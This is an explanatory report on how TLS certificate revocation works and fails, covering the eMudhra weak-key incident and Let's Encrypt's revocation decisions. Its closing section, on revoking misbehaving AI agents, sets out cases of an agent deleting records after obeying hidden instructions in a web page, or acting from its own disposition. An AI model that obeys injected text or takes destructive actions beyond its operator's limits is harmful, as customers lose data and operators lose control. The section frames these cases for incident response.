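The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL). The CA publishes a signed file listing the serial numbers of certificates it has revoked, and each certificate it issues can include the address of that file. A browser downloads the list and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is checking. The list grows with every revocation, so a browser may have to fetch thousands of serial numbers to look up one. A browser that keeps a copy for a few days to save traffic misses any certificates the CA revokes in the meantime.

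With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks a single certificate instead of downloading the list. It sends the serial number to the CA's server, which returns a short signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". This uses less data, but it delays the page and lets the CA see which site someone at that internet address is visiting. The answer can also be wrong if the CA's records are wrong. DigiNotar's server answered "good" for the false Google certificate.

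With either method, the browser maker has to choose what happens when no answer arrives. Under hard-fail, the browser rejects the certificate. An outage at one large CA would then cut off all its customers' websites, and an attacker could cause one by flooding the CA's servers. Hotel guests might not be able to open a secure Wi-Fi login page, because the network blocks the CA's server until they have logged in. Browser makers therefore mostly chose soft-fail, which accepts the certificate if there is no answer.

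### How an attacker defeats a soft-fail check

Suppose a thief has stolen a bank's private key, and the CA has revoked the matching certificate. To use the key, the thief has to intercept traffic between a customer and the bank, perhaps by running the Wi-Fi in a café. When the customer opens the bank's website, the thief's machine answers with the revoked certificate and proves that it holds the key. The browser then sends the CA a status request over the same Wi-Fi, and the thief discards the request. After a few seconds without an answer, the browser accepts the certificate.

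The CA signs its answers, but that doesn't stop the thief, because he doesn't need to forge one. He could also record a "good" answer from before the revocation and replay it until it expires, often several days later. In 2012 Adam Langley of Google compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, and Chrome stopped making them for most certificates.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because an attacker who diverts traffic near the bank's server, or falsifies only the bank's internet address, may not control the customer's connection to the CA. DigiNotar's attacker let the status requests through, so Fox-IT could count them. An accurate answer from DigiNotar would have protected those users, at least until the attacker started blocking the requests.

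### Stapling the answer to the certificate

In OCSP stapling, the website fetches the CA's signed answer in advance and sends it with the certificate. The browser no longer has to contact the CA, which removes the delay and the privacy problem.

Stapling doesn't stop someone who has stolen a website's key, because the thief can leave out the CA's answer on whether the certificate has been revoked. A browser that treats stapling as optional will then accept the certificate or fall back on a soft-fail check. To prevent this, a CA can include a "must-staple" flag in the certificate, which tells browsers to reject it unless a fresh answer is attached. The thief can't delete the flag without invalidating the CA's signature. But Chrome never enforced it, and many web servers handled stapling unreliably, so site owners risked outages for little benefit. The flag is also useless against an attacker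 who holds a CA's key and can issue a new certificate without it.

### What Liu and colleagues found in 2015

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu et al., 2015) tested how well these methods worked together. It compared the certificates that websites served during 74 scans of the public internet with the CAs' revocation data, and found that 8% had been revoked. This share was much higher than usual because the scans covered the months after the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a software bug that exposed websites' private keys.

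Researchers tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on websites with revoked certificates. In some tests they revoked an intermediate certificate instead of the site's own, and in others they made the revocation server unreachable. With default settings, no browser both made every check it should have and rejected the certificate when the server didn't answer. Phone browsers never checked for revocation, so a bank that revoked a stolen certificate in 2015 did not protect customers who used them.

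Finally, the researchers examined the list of revocations that Google sent to Chrome, which contained 0.35% of the revocations they knew of. A website owner who had asked for an ordinary revocation therefore could not count on Chrome to act on it. Google had designed the list mainly for emergencies, so this figure is weak evidence of how Chrome would handle a compromised CA.

### Lists that browser makers deliver

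Google's list takes a third approach, in which the browser maker collects revocations and sends them to browsers in advance. The browser checks a copy stored on the user's device, so it makes no request that an attacker could block. The attacker would instead have to block the browser's updates continuously until the attack, which is much harder than blocking one request.

Google's lists, called CRLSets, are small and can block a public key as well as an individual certificate. Mozilla introduced OneCRL in 2015 for revoked intermediate certificates, which are few enough that a complete list stays short. Revoked site certificates, by contrast, number in the millions.

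CRLite, which Larisch and colleagues proposed in 2017, compresses the complete list of revoked certificates using Bloom filters. These are compact tables that match every item stored in them but sometimes also match an item that isn't. A single filter would therefore block some good certificates. The designers used Certificate Transparency logs to find nearly every certificate in existence, so that they could identify the false matches in advance and store corrections.

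Suppose there are 100,000 certificates, of which 1,000 have been revoked, and each filter has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

1. The first filter stores the 1,000 revoked certificates. It also raises an alarm for about 990 of the 99,000 good ones.
2. The second filter stores those 990 good certificates. It also matches about 10 of the 1,000 revoked ones.
3. The third filter stores those 10 revoked certificates. It also matches about 10 of the 990 good ones.
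4. The fourth filter stores those 10 good certificates, and will probably match none of the 10 revoked ones.

To check a certificate, the browser goes through the filters in order until one doesn't match. The certificate is good if that filter is the first or third, and revoked if it is the second or fourth. A certificate that matches all four is good. The filters hold about 2,010 entries in total, which take up 2.4 kilobytes at roughly 9.6 bits per entry. A plain list of 1,000 serial numbers of 16 bytes each would take up 16 kilobytes. The result is correct for every certificate that the builders checked.

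Mozilla turned on CRLite in desktop Firefox in 2025, using a more compact structure based on the same principle. CRLite still can't cover certificates its builders haven't seen, or revocations more recent than the browser's last update. Chrome still relies on CRLSets, so an ordinary revocation may never reach its users.

Online revocation checks are disappearing. Since 2024 the CA/Browser Forum has required CAs to publish certificate revocation lists (CRLs) but no longer requires them to support OCSP, the protocol for online checks. Let's Encrypt, a free CA that issues more certificates than any other, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. CRLs now serve as source data for browser makers, who can download them in bulk and build their own lists.

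### Eight private keys below 256

eMudhra's failure began on 30 April 2025 with a key ceremony, the supervised procedure by which a CA creates its keys. Some customers wanted their data kept in a particular region, so eMudhra planned to export several new intermediate keys to data centres in the United States and Europe. It added a rehearsal of the export to its usual script. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's account of what followed.

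The script created a sound key for each intermediate inside a hardware security module. It then encrypted the key for transport, decrypted it and imported it back into the module. This left each CA with two objects that had the same label. eMudhra's staff did not realise that the second object held a different key, and used the second set to request the intermediates' certificates. eMudhra's own root signed these certificates, and Sectigo, unaware of the mistake, cross-signed the ones for websites. As Hochstein observes, the flaw came from a test that eMudhra ran to meet customers' security requirements.

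The replacement keys had almost no randomness. A private key of this type is a secret number d, and the public key is the point

Q = d × G

where G is a publicly known point on a curve, and multiplying by d means adding G to itself d times under the curve's own rules for addition. If d is a random 384-bit number, working back from Q to d takes around 2^192 steps, far more than any computer could perform. eMudhra's eight numbers were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, according to an Ars Technica report quoted by Tsai (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*. Anyone could calculate G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on, and compare each result with the public key printed in the certificate. The first of those keys falls on the fourth try, and none takes more than 237.

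According to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, eMudhra acknowledged that the intermediates had also passed two independent audits. Two cases of late disclosure had provided other chances to check. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, an incident record from 2025, concerns an intermediate that eMudhra generated on the day of the ceremony and disclosed late. In the other case, eMudhra assured Mozilla Bugzilla readers that the intermediates were "generated correctly". Some of these intermediates may have been among the eight. The discussion was about paperwork, although a program could have tested their public keys in less than a second.

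A researcher who goes by Wayne finally noticed the problem. According to the website *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), he signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight private keys and sent the signatures to the root programs. Anyone could check the signatures against eMudhra's certificates, so the root programs did not have to wait for eMudhra to confirm the report.

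### Three hours for Firefox, days for other systems

Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) records that Wayne's report reached Google at 18:05 UTC on Saturday 17 October 2026. It reached Mozilla at 20:06. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla finished blocking the intermediates through OneCRL at 22:59, and users did not have to update or restart Firefox. Google also blocked them that day through a CRLSet. eMudhra later said it had revoked the certificates within 14 hours.

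Apple began its block on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. The root programs had kept the problem quiet until they could protect their own users. They told the maintainers of other root lists on 19 October, only a day before they told the public. A longer delay would also have been risky, because anyone who examined the published certificates could have found the keys.

Two of the eight intermediates were for signing software. The other six were for websites, and each had two certificates, as Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* explains. One led to an eMudhra root called G3, and the other, a cross-certificate from Sectigo, led to an older root that Sectigo uses for many unrelated sites. Anyone blocking individual certificates therefore had to find all twelve. Google instead blocked the intermediates' public keys, which covered both certificates for each intermediate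 and any others with the same key.

On 20 October Mozilla also removed the G3 root from its root store. Jackson explained that Firefox did not need this, but that other software copies Mozilla's root store without using OneCRL. He advised the maintainers of such software to do nothing if their programs reliably checked for revocation and rejected certificates when the check got no answer. Otherwise, he advised them to block the intermediates, or to consider removing the roots if they couldn't.

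The last option, removing G3, broke legitimate websites whose certificates depended on it and left the route through Sectigo open. Removing Sectigo's root as well would have closed that route but broken sites that had nothing to do with eMudhra. A program that can only add or remove whole roots cannot precisely target a single bad intermediate.

### Command-line tools, containers and forgotten machines

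Apple's block protected some programs on a Mac but not others. From 19 October, it covered Safari, Mail and every app that uses Apple's security software. But several command-line tools that come with macOS or Apple's developer software, including curl and git, read trusted roots from a separate file. They check neither Apple's block nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate. Apple said it would fix them in a later update. Until then, an administrator could delete the blocked roots from the file by hand, but a system update might put them back.

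These tools download software and move data between servers, often without anyone watching. Unlike browsers, they accept certificates that are missing from the public logs. Before the block, the logs contained no certificates from the compromised intermediates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* concludes that nobody could have attacked the main browsers during those 18 months, but that nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against other software.

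Most maintainers acted quickly once they knew. The same website lists corrected versions of Ubuntu, Debian and several other Linux distributions, as well as Go, Node.js and the root list used by many Python programs. Fixes for FreeBSD and Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, were still pending when the list was compiled. After a fix is released, somebody still has to install it on every affected machine. Containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need, often include their own copy of the root list, so updating the computer they run on doesn't update that copy.

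In an Ars Technica interview that Tsai quotes, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptographic software, said the clean-up would be "bigger than Heartbleed". He expected household devices, forgotten Linux machines and abandoned tools to remain vulnerable for a very long time. Brian Fox of the security firm Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where their lists of trusted roots are. Without one, they can't tell when the clean-up is finished.

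It is less clear how much attackers have gained from this. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), published on 30 October, examined attempted exploitation and warned that any unpatched connection remained open to attack. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), a second-hand summary of Cloudflare's data, reports that these attempts took place in a single week and that someone created a forged certificate less than an hour after Mozilla's incident record became public. Some of the attempts may have come from people testing their own systems, and the count does not show how many attacks succeeded. If the reported time of the forgery is right, many maintainers had about a day between their confidential warning and the first forged certificate.

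### India's inquiry and eMudhra's exit

On 21 October, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology formed a team to investigate. According to EconoTimes' *India Forms Team to Probe eMudhra’s Weak Certificate Keys* (2026), the ministry described the effect on Indian websites as brief and very limited. CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, said that eMudhra's government-regulated digital signatures were unaffected. IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026) reports that officials were asking other operators whether they had similar problems.

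eMudhra stressed that seven of the eight intermediates had never gone into service, and that the eighth had issued no certificates. This was less reassuring than it sounded. An attacker could forge a certificate with an unused key just as easily, because browsers had trusted the intermediate since eMudhra created it. The company also said that removing the G3 root would affect only one group of customers, in the United States. But two Indian government websites appear among the failures reported to Mozilla. One belongs to the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, and the other is the portal where small businesses register. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra*, the record of the 2026 incident, lists both complaints as duplicates, although the listing does not establish which change broke the sites.

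On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. Its chairman, V. Srinivasan, said the business brought in about 1% of revenue and that compliance requirements had made it costly. He blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. eMudhra promised to run its revocation services until every certificate had expired or been replaced, and to give the root programs a full report on the cause. By 30 October it had appointed the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident, according to webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026).

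Google removed eMudhra's G3 root from Chrome's root store but still had to decide about eMudhra's other root, G1, which had no known weak keys. Root programs and members of the public asked eMudhra how it created and handled its keys. In the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google said the answers had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the eight keys. It announced a distrust-after date of 16 November 2026 for G1.

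Google blocked the intermediates within hours because it had a mathematical proof, but took weeks to decide what to do about G1, for which it had only incomplete answers. A gradual cut-off was reasonable for a root with no known bad keys, especially as its owner was already leaving the market. Mozilla's incident record was still open on 10 November, and eMudhra had not yet publicly established why re-importing a sound key had produced the number four.

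### The exposure window

The time during which a program would accept a bad credential can be written as

exposure window = time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver + remaining acceptance

Time to notice runs from the failure until someone able to act learns of it. In DigiNotar's case, it ended only when the Google certificate became public, because DigiNotar had not disclosed its own discovery. Time to decide ends when someone with the power to revoke orders a block. Time to deliver ends when the block, or an update containing it, becomes available. Remaining acceptance is how long a particular program keeps accepting the credential after that, because nobody has installed the update or because no update exists.

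For eMudhra, the window opened on 30 April 2025, and Wayne's report came 535 days later. Mozilla took 2 hours and 53 minutes to decide and deliver, and its published times do not separate the two steps. The table also combines these steps for the other systems and rounds their times to whole days. The Linux server is an invented example in which the administrator installs the fix 30 days after its release.

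| System | Notice | Decide and deliver | Remaining acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, connected to the internet | 535 days | 3 hours | Almost none | 535 days |
| iPhone, connected to the internet | 535 days | 2 days | Almost none | 537 days |
| Windows, connected to the internet | 535 days | 3 days | Almost none | 538 days |
| Linux server | 535 days | 3 days | 30 days | 568 days |
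| Device that ignores revocation and never gets an update | 535 days | Never | Until April 2040 | About 15 years |

These totals overstate the danger for the browsers, since an attacker would also have had to put the forged certificate in a public log, but they still show which delays were longest. Mozilla's response took up less than one four-thousandth of Firefox's window, so even an instant block would barely have shortened it. Testing every new intermediate for weak keys could have removed almost all of that window. Noticing the problem on the first day would not have helped the abandoned device.

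An average across all devices can also mislead. Suppose that 99% of the devices that need an update get it after an average of 10 days, and that the other 1% never do and accept the intermediates for another 4,900 days. The average remaining acceptance is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 4,900 = 58.9 days

The 1% of devices that were forgotten account for 49 of those days. Finding and replacing half of them would save more than 24 days, compared with about five days from halving the time everyone else takes to update. A revocation can therefore reach nearly everyone and still leave most of the total exposure in place.

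Programs that receive no updates keep accepting a bad credential until it expires. Here the lifetime of the intermediate certificates mattered, and eMudhra had set it at 15 years. Shorter lifetimes for website certificates would not have helped, because an attacker with an intermediate's key can keep issuing new ones.

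## Making credentials cheap to replace: Let's Encrypt

CAs could limit the damage from revocations that never reach browsers by issuing certificates that last only a few weeks. This was long impractical because website owners usually had to pay for each certificate and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that opened to the public in December 2015, made replacement free and automatic, and it is now the largest CA on the web. It has also twice left certificates in use even though the rules required it to revoke them.

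### How a new CA became the largest

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), an American nonprofit, runs Let's Encrypt. According to ISRG (2025), its first sponsors were Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust, an established CA. Mozilla therefore helped create a CA that its own root program has to police.

A new CA's certificates are useless until browsers accept its root, and devices that no longer get updates may never accept it. IdenTrust solved this by cross-signing Let's Encrypt's key with one of its trusted roots. ISRG says it could not have launched the service without this help.

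Much of Let's Encrypt's early growth came from companies that host other people's websites. Aas (2016), in *Progress Towards 100% HTTPS, June 2016*, credits OVH, WordPress.com and Shopify, among others, with helping it pass five million certificates in its first seven months. By 2019 it had more valid certificates than all other browser-trusted CAs combined, according to its founders' paper, *Let's Encrypt*. It issued ten million certificates on some days in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *A Note from our Executive Director*), although many replaced certificates that were about to expire.

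Let's Encrypt says it now serves more than 700 million websites, but that number depends on how websites are counted. EFF points out that www.eff.org and eff.org are two names for what most people would call one site, while a single domain such as wordpress.com can hold many unrelated blogs. Let's Encrypt's share of the web is easier to interpret. W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026) found Let's Encrypt certificates on 60.7% of all websites in January 2026.

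### Proving control of a domain without a human

Let's Encrypt can afford to give certificates away because software does nearly all the work. A program on the website's server, called a client, talks to the CA through a protocol called ACME. One widely used client is EFF's Certbot, which looks after nearly 50 million domains, according to Portnoy and Warren (2026), in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites*. To get a certificate for example.org, the client and the CA go through these steps:

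1. The client creates a key for its account and asks for a certificate for example.org.
2. Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, which includes a random token.
3. The client puts a file at an agreed address on example.org. The file contains the token and a fingerprint of the account key.
4. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. If the contents are right, whoever holds the account key also controls the website.
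5. The client sends the public key it wants certified. Let's Encrypt signs the certificate and the client installs it.

The exchange can take seconds. In another version of the challenge, the client puts the proof in the domain's DNS records, which works even if the domain has no public website.

Step 4 is the weak point because an attacker who can divert internet traffic could send Let's Encrypt to a different machine and answer the challenge there. According to the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together*, attackers have obtained certificates this way many times, and one such attack caused losses of about $2 million. CAs now have to repeat the check from several places on the internet because diverting traffic from all of them at once is much harder. Newsroom America's *Let's Encrypt to Cut Certificate Lifetimes to 64 Days From February 2027* (2026) reports that Let's Encrypt planned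 to increase the number of checks from five to seven in November 2026.

### Three million certificates with a missing check

On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered a bug in how it checked CAA records, in which domain owners name the CAs allowed to issue certificates for their domains. Let's Encrypt relied on a client's proof of control over a domain for 30 days, but it had to recheck the CAA record before issuing if more than eight hours had passed. Security Affairs' *Let's Encrypt CA is revoking over 3 Million TLS certificates due to a bug* (2020) quotes Let's Encrypt's explanation that if a request covered ten domains that needed rechecking, the software picked one and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt could therefore issue a new certificate for a domain even if the owner's CAA record forbade it.

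Staff stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the bug and fixed it in a little over two hours. They then had until 03:00 UTC on 5 March to revoke 3,048,289 faulty certificates. In a Bugzilla record, *Let's Encrypt*, ISRG's executive director, Josh Aas, asked the root programs for an exemption, arguing that harm would have required an unlikely series of events. Mozilla refused, saying that a CA has to decide for itself whether revoking would do more harm than breaking the rule.

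Let's Encrypt revoked 1,711,396 of the certificates by the deadline, or 56%. Their owners had already replaced nearly all of these. It also revoked 445 certificates for domains whose CAA records forbade it to issue, the only ones where the missing check had clearly mattered. It did not revoke the other 1,336,893, and its scans found about two thirds of those still in use.

Its main argument was that mass revocation would make people less safe. Visitors to a broken site would search for the error message, and the top result for Firefox explained how to turn revocation checks off. Few people who did so would turn them on again. Other visitors would get used to clicking past warnings, as Google had feared in Symantec's case.

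Sophos, a security company, had explained the case for revoking the certificates anyway: even if a CA is 99% certain that a check would have succeeded, it has to carry out the check to keep the process "objective and honest". A commenter on Bugzilla told Let's Encrypt that its first explanation lacked details Mozilla required, including a timetable for the remaining certificates.

Let's Encrypt then published one. Twice a week it looked for certificates that their owners had replaced, and revoked them. The number left fell faster than it would have through expiry alone:

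| Date in 2020 | Certificates left | Forecast from expiry alone |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 685,234 | 870,074 |
| 27 April | 327,352 | 604,812 |
| 4 May | 124,940 | 532,821 |
| 26 May | 18,111 | 145,672 |

The last one was gone by 29 May. Entrust's share in 2024 was almost the same, at 55%, and its delays were part of why browsers stopped trusting it. Let's Encrypt had a stronger case for leniency because it had reported the bug within hours, had fewer earlier failures, and promised to build a system that would let its customers replace millions of certificates before a deadline.

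### One second too long

That system did not exist yet when Let's Encrypt next needed it. On 8 June 2021 an outsider, Jesper Kristensen, reported that its certificates lasted one second longer than its published policy allowed. jaas (2021) explains in a second Bugzilla record, *Let's Encrypt*, that the software added exactly 90 days to the start time. Under the internet standard for certificates, the final second also counts, so each certificate was valid for 90 days and one second. The error affected all of Let's Encrypt's unexpired certificates, about 185 million.

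The certificates' lifetimes were well under the industry's limit, which was then 398 days. But the Baseline Requirements also require a CA to revoke certificates that breach its own policy, in this case within five days. Let's Encrypt fixed the software early on 9 June and decided 11 minutes later not to revoke any certificates for the time being. It soon said it had no plans to revoke them later either.

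Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt defended the decision not to revoke in another record called *Let's Encrypt* (2021), which he filed as aaron. He wrote that revocation would not benefit the web, that many browsers treated the certificates as lasting 90 days anyway, and that the industry did not agree that this was misissuance. Critics replied that Mozilla had explicitly ruled out "it isn't a security risk" as an excuse, and that Gable had offered no binding date for a remedy. His colleague Jacob Hoffman-Andrews then argued more fully that revoking so many certificates would teach people to ignore warnings, and that some website owners might give up encryption because it seemed unreliable. He admitted that this was much the same argument as in 2020, and that Let's Encrypt should have made more progress since.

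One critic asked how this differed from a CA that refuses to revoke a single bank's certificate because the bank's customers might see warnings. Let's Encrypt answered that a busy bank would find a way to replace one certificate quickly. But it had no fixed threshold and left the decision to whoever was on call. The critic remained uncomfortable but accepted that hundreds of millions of certificates were a different matter, given that Let's Encrypt now had a plan with dates.

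Others thought the case absurd. In the mailing-list thread *Treating timestamps as instants or intervals* (2021), Peter Gutmann mocked it as "compliance bingo". A commenter on Bugzilla made the more practical objection that punishing small slips encourages CAs to write vague policies. Let's Encrypt had just changed its policy from "90 days" to "less than 100 days".

Let's Encrypt was right not to revoke the certificates, since breaking much of the web over one second would have protected nobody. But the largest CA could also conveniently cite its own size as an exceptional circumstance. A small CA with the same fault would have had a weaker excuse for not revoking.

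After someone asked Let's Encrypt in October 2021 to revoke one certificate because of a compromised key, it also revoked 134,405 others that used the same key. But in a 2020 complaint titled *Let's Encrypt*, mpalmer accused the certificate authority of missing the 24-hour revocation deadline after he reported 42 certificates and near-final versions of certificates with compromised keys.

### Telling clients to renew early

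Let's Encrypt's promised remedy is ACME Renewal Information (ARI). Before ARI, clients renewed on their own schedules, usually a fixed number of days before expiry. As Böck (2020) notes in *The Let's Encrypt Certificate Authority Authorization incident*, a CA had no way to ask a client to renew sooner. It could only email the certificate's owner, if it had an address.

With ARI, the client regularly checks with the CA when to renew each certificate. The CA returns a start and end time, normally some weeks before expiry, and the client picks a moment between them. If the CA has to revoke a million certificates tomorrow, it changes the renewal time for those certificates to "now". The clients fetch replacements at their next check, and the CA can then revoke the old certificates without breaking anything. It can also stagger the times so that the clients don't all renew at once.

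Let's Encrypt had committed to launching a test version of ARI by 12 November 2021 and did so eight days early. ARI is now a standard that any CA can use, and the Chrome Root Program wants more CAs to adopt it.

A client that checks ARI every six hours has enough time to meet even a 24-hour deadline. But ARI doesn't help a site whose client doesn't support it or whose owner installs certificates by hand. It would not have been enough for Alegeus, the company that sued DigiCert, if Alegeus still had to coordinate each replacement with hundreds of customers.

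### How a short lifetime limits the harm

Let's Encrypt has issued 90-day certificates from the beginning. Aas (2015) gave two reasons for this in *Why ninety-day lifetimes for certificates?*: stolen keys and misissued certificates stop working sooner, and frequent renewal pushes website owners to automate it.

The rest of the industry is also shortening certificate lifetimes. The maximum certificate lifetime was five years in 2012, according to acmeprotocol.dev's *Certificate Lifetime*, and is now falling from 200 days to 100 and then 47. Let's Encrypt plans to move ahead of that schedule by cutting its standard certificates to 64 days in February 2027 and 45 days in February 2028, according to its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025). It already offers six-day certificates to anyone who wants them.

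Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce how long a thief can use a stolen key if revocation fails completely. If the certificate lasts L days, the thief can use it for L days at most. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) advises owners to renew about two thirds of the way through. If owners do this, a certificate in use is L/3 days old on average and has 2L/3 days left.

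Now suppose instead that the revocation reaches 95% of browsers after one day and never reaches the other 5%. These figures are invented. The average exposure per browser, in days, is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2L/3

| Lifetime (L) | Longest exposure if revocation fails | Average if revocation fails | Average if revocation reaches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | 265 days | 14.2 days |
| 200 days | 200 days | 133 days | 7.6 days |
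| 100 days | 100 days | 67 days | 4.3 days |
| 47 days | 47 days | 31 days | 2.5 days |
| 6 days | 6 days | 4 days | 1.2 days |

A six-day certificate that nobody revokes is therefore less dangerous, on average, than a 398-day certificate whose revocation reaches 95% of browsers. Accordingly, the CA/Browser Forum's rules do not require such short-lived certificates to be revoked.

Shorter lifetimes also made it easier for Let's Encrypt to stop supporting OCSP in 2025. It did so mainly to protect people's privacy, but also because answering OCSP requests took a lot of resources.

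The limit works only if the thief can't get or use a newer certificate. If a website keeps the same key when it renews, the stolen key will also match the new certificate. A thief who still controls the server can pass the next ACME challenge and get a new certificate.

Short lifetimes also make it easier for a CA to wait instead of revoking, and Let's Encrypt cited its 90-day limit when it asked for the exemption in 2020. The argument is fair, because if the certificates had lasted 825 days, the longest the rules then allowed, some of the faulty ones could have remained valid until June 2022. But waiting is acceptable only when the certificates are probably harmless, since even 45 days is a long time for a certificate to remain valid after its key is stolen.

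### Should a CA police what websites publish?

Free, automatic certificates are as useful to criminals as to anyone else. In October 2015, Aas argued that CAs should still not try to judge websites' content. A CA that has checked only who controls a domain knows little about the site when it issues the certificate and nothing about what the owner adds later. Google and Microsoft already scan the web for dangerous pages and warn people through their browsers. As a compromise, Let's Encrypt at first refused certificates to domains on Google's list of dangerous sites, but it stopped checking the list in 2019.

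Critics pointed to the certificates issued to phishing sites, which imitate a company to steal passwords. In March 2017 Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, which sells certificates, counted about 15,000 Let's Encrypt certificates for domains with "PayPal" in the name, and estimated from a sample that nearly all of them belonged to phishing sites. Many people had learned to look for the padlock symbol as a sign of safety, and these sites had one. A CA could have spotted such names before issuing a certificate, while a blocklist usually catches a phishing site only after it has gone online.

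Lynch's employer competed with Let's Encrypt, but the objection has some merit. A filter on famous names would have stopped the laziest phishers. It would also have blocked some honest sites, and phishers could have switched to names without "PayPal" in them.

Revoking a certificate works even less well against phishing than refusing to issue one. The revocation often doesn't reach the people at risk, and a phishing site may need only a few hours. Revocation can also be too broad, because one certificate may cover a domain with thousands of unrelated pages. If CAs revoked certificates over content, governments and companies would soon ask them to revoke more. Aas was right that a CA should revoke a certificate when what it certified is false or the key is no longer safe, and leave harmful content to those who can see it and block a single page. The padlock misled people because browser makers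 had let it suggest more than a certificate proves.

### Easy to leave other CAs, hard to leave this one

Distrusting a CA now disrupts its customers less because certificates are easier to replace. In 2017, some of Symantec's customers expected replacement to take months of work. Today the customer of a distrusted CA can get a free certificate within minutes. Because ACME is a standard, a site that already uses it may only have to point its client at another CA.

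A current case may show how far this goes. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting CA keys of a common type called P-256 from 15 March 2027. American agencies had just warned of advances in attacks on widely used cryptography. No CA is accused of misconduct, but the scale is similar to that of Symantec's removal. In *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, Hurst (2026) puts the share of unexpired certificates affected at about 23% and reports Chrome's own estimate as 25%. Symantec's removal took 19 months, while Google is allowing 102 days this time. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before the deadline. Most website owners should get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing.

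The CAs have more to do. Most of the affected certificates come from Google's CA, where all nine elliptic-curve intermediates use P-256 keys. Let's Encrypt is not affected because its elliptic-curve CA keys are larger.

The web was lucky in that respect, because distrusting Let's Encrypt would be far harder. If root programs removed it at once, about six in ten websites would show warnings. If they set a distrust-after date instead, its 700 million websites would have to move to other CAs within 90 days, as their certificates expired. That is 7.8 million websites a day, or 15.6 million once its certificates last 45 days. The number of certificates would be lower, because one certificate can cover several websites. But Let's Encrypt itself has issued about ten million certificates a day at its busiest, and other CAs would need to add much of that capacity in weeks.

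Short lifetimes make this dependence riskier. A site that renews two thirds of the way through a certificate's lifetime has 30 days to spare with a 90-day certificate, 15 with a 45-day one and two with a six-day one. In May 2026 Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates because cross-certificates between its own roots and intermediates lacked a required field. According to mySites.guru (2026), Let's Encrypt went back to an older root the same day and replaced the faulty cross-certificates five days later, and websites' certificates stayed valid. A three-day halt would have started to break sites with six-day certificates.

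Root programs would therefore have strong reasons to forgive Let's Encrypt for failures that would get a smaller CA distrusted. Website owners can reduce the problem by setting up their clients to use a second CA if the first fails. That protects an individual site from a short outage, but if Let's Encrypt lost the browsers' trust, hundreds of millions of sites would turn to the same few alternatives. Anyone who might have to revoke trust in a dominant issuer should make sure beforehand that other issuers can take over its work.

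## Deciding what to revoke when an AI agent misbehaves

Let's Encrypt could decline to judge what websites publish because a certificate only confirms who controls a domain. Complaints about AI agents, however, are mostly about what the agents do. An agent can have a genuine credential, work for the company it claims to represent, and still delete a customer's records or order goods that nobody wants. Revoking its credential may stop it, but someone has to find out why it misbehaved before deciding how much to revoke.

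### One act, five possible causes

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records. Someone may have stolen its credential and sent the command from another machine. The agent may have followed hidden instructions in a web page it read. The operator may have configured it badly or given it too much access. A malicious user may have asked for the deletion. Or the model may tend to do such things even when its instructions are sound and its inputs are harmless.

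Different causes of misbehavior call for action at different levels. A session is one run of an agent on one task. An agent may run thousands of sessions, and an operator account may cover many agents. A model version is one release of a provider's model, and many operators may use the same version.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Narrowest sufficient target |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The service's log shows actions missing from the operator's log | Sessions opened with that credential, and the credential |
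| Injected instructions | The act stops when investigators remove the text the agent read | The session, or the agent until its operator can screen out such text |
| Operator's configuration | The act stops when investigators correct the settings | The agent, or the operator account if other agents share the settings |
| Malicious user | The user's request asked for the harm | That user's sessions |
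| Model's own disposition | The act recurs under other operators, with sound settings and clean inputs | The model version |

A narrow revocation is enough only if the cause is unlikely to recur outside what was revoked. An operator that stores credentials carelessly will probably lose the next credential too, and a model that followed instructions hidden on one page may well follow them on another.

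Official definitions leave unclear where an attack ends and a fault in the agent begins. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and cyber defence, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits. The agencies count an action as instructed if an attacker's hidden text directed it, so they don't treat such an action as the primary cause of a control incident. NSA's press release about the guidance (2026) defines control incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which seems to include actions directed by hidden text. Under the stricter definition, a company could report no control incidents even if its agents obeyed every hidden instruction they encountered.

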